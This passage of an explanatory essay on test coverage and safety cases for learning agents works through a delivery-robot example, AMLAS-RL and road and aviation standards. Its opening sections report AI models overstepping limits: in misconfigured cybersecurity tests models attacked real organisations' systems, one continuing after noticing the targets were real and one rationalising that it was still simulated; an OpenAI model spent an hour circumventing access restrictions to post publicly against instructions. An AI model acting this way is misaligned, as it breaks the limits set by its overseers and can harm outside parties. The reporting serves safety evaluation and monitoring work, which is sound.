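Testers can also be wrong about which situations their tests contain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said everything was simulated and the models had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environments, and in six runs the models got into the systems of three real organisations.

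The testers recorded these runs in the wrong coverage cell. They believed they were sampling a sealed simulation, but the same instructions could also describe an environment connected to the outside world. A coverage percentage calculated from the instructions would not have revealed the error, so testers also have to check the actual condition of the environment.

A run in which a model thinks a real system is fictional is also weak evidence about what it will do when it knows the system is real. When the three models involved saw signs that their targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs, Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from so few cases, since the last two models had one run each.

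The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. A score that recorded only whether a model had completed the exercise would not have shown them. The incidents occurred in six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This is not a failure rate for the models in service, because the tests asked the models to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

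### What longer runs revealed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behavior that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods, and it paused access after the behavior appeared.

In one case, a model was instructed to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark it was working on called for a public post. The model spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access and then posted publicly. Earlier models had harmlessly given up when they met such restrictions, so tests of them contained almost no evidence about what a model does after getting past them. A more persistent model reaches those later states much more often, even if the tests and the environment stay the same.

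If every test stops after 100 steps, later states never appear, and importance weights cannot correct for their absence. OpenAI concludes that tests should match real use in the mix of situations and the length of runs. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, a weakness that short tests would tend to miss.

Coverage also depends on whether testers examine single actions or whole sequences, because a sequence of individually acceptable actions can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. A tester who samples single tool calls could find them all acceptable and still miss the failure. OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time, but its new monitor reviews the whole sequence and can pause the run.

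OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests, and it reports that improving on them led to safer behaviour in use. When it reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. These results are evidence about known failures, and new ones may be different. OpenAI also says it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It does not say how many runs that covers, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

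## The argument that risky regions have been tested enough

Suppose the delivery robot has crossed a simulated icy ledge 299 times without a fall, and the ledge comes up in 1% of deliveries. The company would like to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the robot will fall in at most 1 in 10,000 deliveries. Engineers call an argument for such a conclusion, together with its evidence, a *safety case*. This one has seven premises:

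1. The engineers have identified the regions where a wrong action can cause a fall.
2. Testers can recognise these regions and put the robot in them.
3. The tests inside each region resemble deployment, or the testers have weighted the results to correct for the difference.
4. The number of tests and their results support the stated bound.
5. The simulator is accurate in the risky regions.
6. The company deploys the policy that the testers tested, and using it does not change which situations arise.
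7. Everything outside the risky regions is rare, harmless or guarded.

The 299 crossings are evidence only for the fourth premise. The company has to support the other premises by other means, and if even one of them is false, the true rate can be many times higher than 1 in 10,000.

### Finding the risky regions

Engineers usually look for risky regions with a hazard analysis. Senczyszyn and colleagues divide a mission into stages and look for ways the agent could act unsafely in each, such as acting too strongly, too late or not at all. They then test the agent under disturbances. They list eight, including wind of up to 40 miles per hour and sensor readings that arrive up to five frames late. Testing every combination of six settings for each disturbance would take about 1.7 million tests, so they combine grid testing with importance sampling.

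People can still leave out dangers they have not thought of. Senczyszyn and colleagues used successful flights to define the stages of their drone's mission, which were take-off and travel, avoiding obstacles, and landing. One of their three hazards is that the drone fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre, but recovery has no stage of its own, perhaps because successful flights rarely include it.

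Suppose the robot's engineers list the ledge but forget a metal bridge that also ices over, and 1 in 200 deliveries crosses it. With no tests on the bridge, they cannot rule out that the robot falls every time it crosses, so their upper bound on the fall rate is about 1 in 200 deliveries instead of 1 in 10,000.

No analysis can prove that such a list is complete, but engineers can check it against other sources, such as accident records and the failures a fuzz tester finds. They can also have two teams draw up lists separately. If each team finds ten regions and eight appear on both lists, the teams have found 12 regions between them, and a rough estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 8, or 12.5. This estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of danger, which is likely if their members have similar backgrounds.

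The list should also cover the whole *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which the robot has to work, which can be wider than the designers intended. One example from OASISS, a framework from the University of Warwick, is a self-driving system that is not designed for snow but will operate in London, where it sometimes snows. Engineers who use the framework still check whether the training and test scenarios include snow. The list should likewise include ice, even if the delivery company says its robot isn't designed for it, because the ledge will still freeze.

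### Recognising a region and staging it

Testers can count how many tests covered a risky region only if they know which tests did. In Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, for example, the testers recorded attacks on real systems as attacks on simulated ones.

Random mistakes in sorting do little harm. If 30 of the 299 crossings counted as icy were dry, 269 icy ones remain, and the bound on the ledge rises only from 1% to 1.1%. Mistakes that depend on the danger are far more serious. Suppose black ice looks like wet pavement, so the tester's camera misses one icy crossing in five. The missed crossings make up 0.2% of deliveries, and because she has no results for any of them, her bound is about 1 in 500 deliveries.

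She can avoid this by defining the region more broadly, using something she can measure reliably. If the region is "any crossing below 3 °C", it includes black ice whether or not the camera detects it. But if only one in five cold crossings is icy, only about 60 of the 299 tests are on ice. Those 60 tests bound the failure rate on ice at about 5%.

Some regions are hard to stage. A tester can wait for ice or make it, but she can't ask a child to run in front of the robot. She has to use a dummy or a simulator, and then show that the robot responds to the substitute as it would to a child.

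### Tests that resemble deployment

Crossings of the ledge also differ. Suppose the robot carries a heavy load in 25% of crossings in service but in only 5% of the tests. The clean tests bound the failure rate at 1% only for the mix of loads tested. If all of that risk came from heavy loads, the robot could fall in 20% of its loaded crossings, and so in 5% of all crossings in service. The bound per delivery would then rise to 1 in 2,000.

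If the tester knows about the difference, she can correct for it with importance weights or by loading the robot more often. It is harder to know the mix for a service that has not started. The second step of OASISS compares the scenarios with how often each situation arises, but somebody has to supply those frequencies.

Developers can get them by running the system without giving it control. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on aviation rules, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would let developers collect real-world data in such "shadow operations". For the delivery robot, a person would steer while the system logged the policy's choices. This would show how often streets are icy and loads are heavy. But the person decides where the robot goes, and a careful driver may never arrive on the ledge at the speed the policy would choose.

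### Enough tests, with the number fixed beforehand

The 299 clean crossings bound the failure rate on the ledge at 1% if the tester planned to stop there. Suppose instead that the robot falls once in those 299, and she continues to 473 crossings without another fall. That would also bound the rate at 1% if she had planned 473 crossings from the start. But extending the test gives a robot that falls in exactly 1% of crossings a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. She can prevent this by fixing the number of crossings beforehand or by using a statistical method that allows for repeated checks.

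Someone also has to decide what the bound should be. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue aims it hides from its developers. According to the review, a safety case in an established safety-critical field normally compares the risk remaining from each hazard with a target for that hazard. Without a target, the company could call any number of clean crossings enough.

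### A simulator that is accurate on ice

Simulated crossings bound the failure rate only on simulated ice. Engineers can compare the simulator with real crossings, but they usually have the least real data on rare conditions. Thirty crossings on real ice without a failure, taken alone, give an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than 9.5%.

Testers can learn more from each crossing by measuring how far the robot slides. Suppose the simulator predicts an average slide of 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 3. Thirty real crossings would then give the real average to within about 1 centimetre. If it turns out to be 13 centimetres, the simulated ice is not slippery enough. A matching average is weaker evidence that the simulator predicts falls correctly, because the longest slides cause the falls, and thirty crossings may not include one.

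Engineers can allow for the remaining doubt by making the simulated ice more slippery than any they have measured. If the robot still crosses safely, a small error in the measured friction does not matter. This doesn't help with anything the simulator leaves out, such as snow that packs under the wheels.

### The same policy in the same conditions

The bound applies to one version of the policy. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case state when it stops being valid, in terms of the model version, the deployment context and the model's capabilities. It also notes that aviation, rail and nuclear operators keep their safety cases up to date while a system is in use. If the delivery company retrains its network, the count of clean crossings restarts at zero unless engineers can show that the change does not affect the policy's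 behavior on the ledge.

Even an unchanged policy can alter the situations it meets. If the robot delivers reliably, more people beyond the ledge may place orders. A fleet of robots may polish the ice, and pedestrians who learn that robots stop for them may step out more often. If orders increase, the company can recalculate the risk using the new share of trips that cross the ledge. If the ice becomes smoother, the company will need to run new tests.

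The company can detect a change in the mix of deliveries much sooner than a change in the rate of falls. If the share of deliveries that cross the ledge doubles from 1% to 2%, 1,000 deliveries will contain about 20 crossings instead of 10. An alarm set at 16 crossings would go off about 84% of the time, compared with about 5% if the share had stayed at 1%. At a rate of one fall per 10,000 deliveries, the same 1,000 deliveries would probably contain no falls.

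### Everything outside the regions

The company also has to account for the 99% of deliveries that never reach the ledge. If it relies only on untested situations being rare, those situations must together make up less than 1 in 10,000 deliveries. Showing this directly would take as many random deliveries as bounding the total failure rate without dividing deliveries into regions, so engineers instead have to show that most other situations are harmless or covered by a safeguard.

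A robot with a low centre of gravity, for example, may be unable to fall on level, dry ground whatever it does. This claim depends on physics and not on the policy, so nobody has to test every dry street. But it covers only falls, and a robot that stops on a tram line is dangerous even if it stays upright.

Guards have a similar limit. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that shields, which override unsafe actions, work against known hazards but less well against behaviour the designers did not anticipate. A guard that stops the robot in any unfamiliar situation is more general. Suppose 0.4% of deliveries involve a situation that no test included, and the robot might fall in all of them. The guard would have to catch 97.5% of those deliveries to reduce the risk of a fall in an untested situation to 1 in 10,000 deliveries.

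The tester also needs evidence for that figure, but she has no examples of the situations the guard is for. At best, she can hide some known situations from the guard's designers and check whether the guard stops the robot in them. This test is fair only if the hidden situations are about as unusual as the ones nobody has thought of.

### Whether training coverage is evidence of safety

None of the seven premises is about training. If a robot has been trained on ice thousands of times, those visits can't enter the statistical bound, because they come from earlier policies, and each fall changed the policy that followed. The robot's engineers would still like the visits to count as evidence.

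Wide training coverage of a risky region could be evidence that a robot is safe there. Suppose robots that never fall on ice are twice as likely to have had wide training coverage on ice as robots that fall in 1% of crossings. Learning that a robot had such coverage would then double the odds that it is the kind that never falls. Sixty-nine crossings without a fall would also double those odds, because a robot that falls 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing them all.

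But researchers have to measure that factor of two by testing many robots with different training records. They have no agreed figure for it, and results so far are mixed. Agents with wider coverage behaved more safely on the grid with lava, but training on ring positions did not protect KataGo from new ring positions, and in Four Rooms the method with wider coverage did worse.

Until such a measurement exists, training coverage is better used to decide where to test. If the robot never visited the ledge in training, the tester has a strong reason to start there, but even a thousand training visits would not reduce the 299 crossings she needs.

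### Assurance for agents that learn by acting

Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for making such arguments about systems that learn. It guides engineers through development and supplies patterns for the safety case. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes its use for an automated valet parking system. The engineers had to show that their data were correctly labelled, represented the target domain and covered it sufficiently in training, validation and testing.

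AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which engineers can inspect the data before training begins. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it for agents that produce their own data. Their version, AMLAS-RL, keeps four properties that the data should have:

- Relevance means that the data match the operating domain. For an agent, the simulated sensor readings should resemble those of the deployed system.
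- Accuracy means that the data are correct, so a simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics.
- Balance concerns how the data are distributed. The training plan should encourage exploration and return the agent to states where appropriate.
- Completeness is coverage of the operating domain, so the simulator has to include the conditions the agent will meet.

Engineers can check relevance, accuracy and much of completeness by examining the simulator, but balance depends on what the agent does. AMLAS-RL therefore replaces the fixed datasets of AMLAS with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. But engineers still set the data requirements before they design the reward, and the reward affects which states the agent explores. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and leave it to future work.

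A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it secret, so the developers cannot adjust the agent to pass those particular tests. This protection weakens if the agent fails, because under AMLAS-RL the developers then return to an earlier stage with the test results. The verification team therefore needs new tests for the next version.

### The vehicle near the obstacle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on a simulated vehicle with two driven wheels. It has to reach a goal within 250 steps, before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. They require the vehicle to reach the goal with probability at least 60%, spend no more than 20 steps of a mission in unsafe zones, and collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The 20-step limit came from a hazard analysis of the goods the vehicle carries.

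The developers trained the vehicle for 500 episodes with every object in a random place. They let episodes run for up to 500 steps, twice the energy supply, to encourage exploration. During training they recorded rewards, successes, collisions and time in unsafe zones. These records don't show which states the vehicle visited, so they can't show whether it explored enough.

The developers then ran 1,000 trials of their own. The verification team ran 500 random trials and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour and calculated the same quantities from that model.

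| | Developers' trials | Random trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided with the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude from these results that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but cannot meet the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They advise the developers to revisit the plans. The figures only partly support this conclusion.

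For the goal, the 95% interval is about 56.5% to 65.1% in the random trials and 51.5% to 63.7% near the obstacle. Both intervals include 60%, so neither set of trials shows whether the vehicle meets the requirement. If the vehicle kept succeeding in 60.8% of trials, the team would need about 10,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60%. The 3.2-percentage-point difference between the two sets could also easily be due to chance.

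The model does not settle the question either. If a team builds such a model by counting what happened in complete trials, and starts it from the same mix of positions, the calculated chance of reaching the goal equals the share of trials that reached it. The 60.4% is then equivalent to the result of 5,000 more random trials, with an interval of about 59.0% to 61.8%. Such a model is more useful for other questions, such as where on its route the vehicle is most likely to crash. The published formulas also swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal, so the first check, as printed, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest this is a misprint.

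The requirement applies to missions as a whole, so even a rate clearly below 60% near the obstacle would not by itself mean the system fails it. The team would also have to know what share of missions begin near the obstacle.

The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, so an average below 20 does not show that the vehicle met it. The random trials contained about 7,755 steps in unsafe zones, enough for 369 of the 500 missions to have broken the limit with 21 steps each. An average above 20 proves that some missions broke the limit. Near the obstacle, at least four of the 250 trials must have done so, since no trial can last longer than 250 steps. Imrie and colleagues are right that the vehicle failed this requirement there, but it may well have failed in the random trials too. A count of the missions that exceeded 20 steps would have shown whether it did.

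The random trials support the requirement only for collisions, where the interval is about 3.4% to 7.4% and the limit is 10%. Near the obstacle, where a collision seems most likely, the interval is about 4.3% to 10.9%, so the team can't rule out a rate above the limit there. The developers' figure of 7.56% can't be a share of exactly 1,000 trials, because that would mean 75.6 collisions.

Imrie and colleagues also say that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. This is reasonable because the vehicle exists only in simulation, so the example does not test the premise about the simulator's accuracy. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

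### Standards for road vehicles

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that work as designed but are dangerous because their specification or performance is inadequate. A robot that brakes on ice because it learned to brake would be a similar case.

Under ISO 21448, engineers evaluate known and unknown scenarios separately, estimate the risk that remains from each, and then decide whether they can recommend the vehicle for release. The standard also includes a process for observing vehicles in operation and resolving problems. The ledge would be a known scenario and the forgotten bridge would be an unknown one, so ISO 21448 deals with much the same issues as the first, fourth, sixth and seventh premises. The 2022 edition is still current, though ISO had a working draft of a revision in July 2026.

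ISO 21448 defines its subject by what the vehicle does, regardless of how its software learned to do it. A separate document from BSI, Britain's national standards body, covers learning itself. *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue that a vehicle is safe, but it concentrates on machine learning in general rather than the details of particular methods. Engineers who use reinforcement learning therefore have to work out for themselves what to measure when the agent chooses its own training data.

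UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, starts from the safety case. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, considers both ISO 21448 and UL 4600 insufficient for AI that learns from data, partly because the operating domain is hard to specify mathematically. TNO offers its own work in this area, so it has an interest in finding the standards incomplete. Its point about the operating domain is still fair, because a tester cannot calculate what share of a domain she has covered if nobody has defined its limits.

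### Aviation and reinforcement learning

EASA has begun to address reinforcement learning directly, but not yet in binding rules. Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, focused on supervised learning and left reinforcement learning to a later update. The guidance addresses whether the data used to train and verify a model are complete and representative. Even for supervised learning, EASA said it would at first accept no learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft systems, because it had little experience of the guidance in operation.

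In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper that includes reinforcement learning and extends to operations where the human user is not present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

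In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask developers. These include where the boundaries of the intended operational domain are, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will notice changes in the data after deployment. EASA does not specify in the paper how much coverage is enough. An earlier project for EASA looked for practical ways to check that a dataset is complete and representative and that it handles unusual cases. Its results include a guide to choosing among the available methods.

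According to mefby's summary of the proposed Issue 03, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. Developers instead declare the conditions the system can handle and show that it stays within them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to define those conditions and trace them through to the neural network.

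The declared conditions also leave out situations that a reinforcement learning agent creates through its own actions. A domain usually lists conditions the agent does not choose, such as weather, terrain and traffic, but the agent's actions determine its speed, its position and its distance from obstacles. An engineer could therefore test the delivery robot in every permitted combination of weather and street, starting each test from the depot, and never see it arrive on the ledge too fast to cross.
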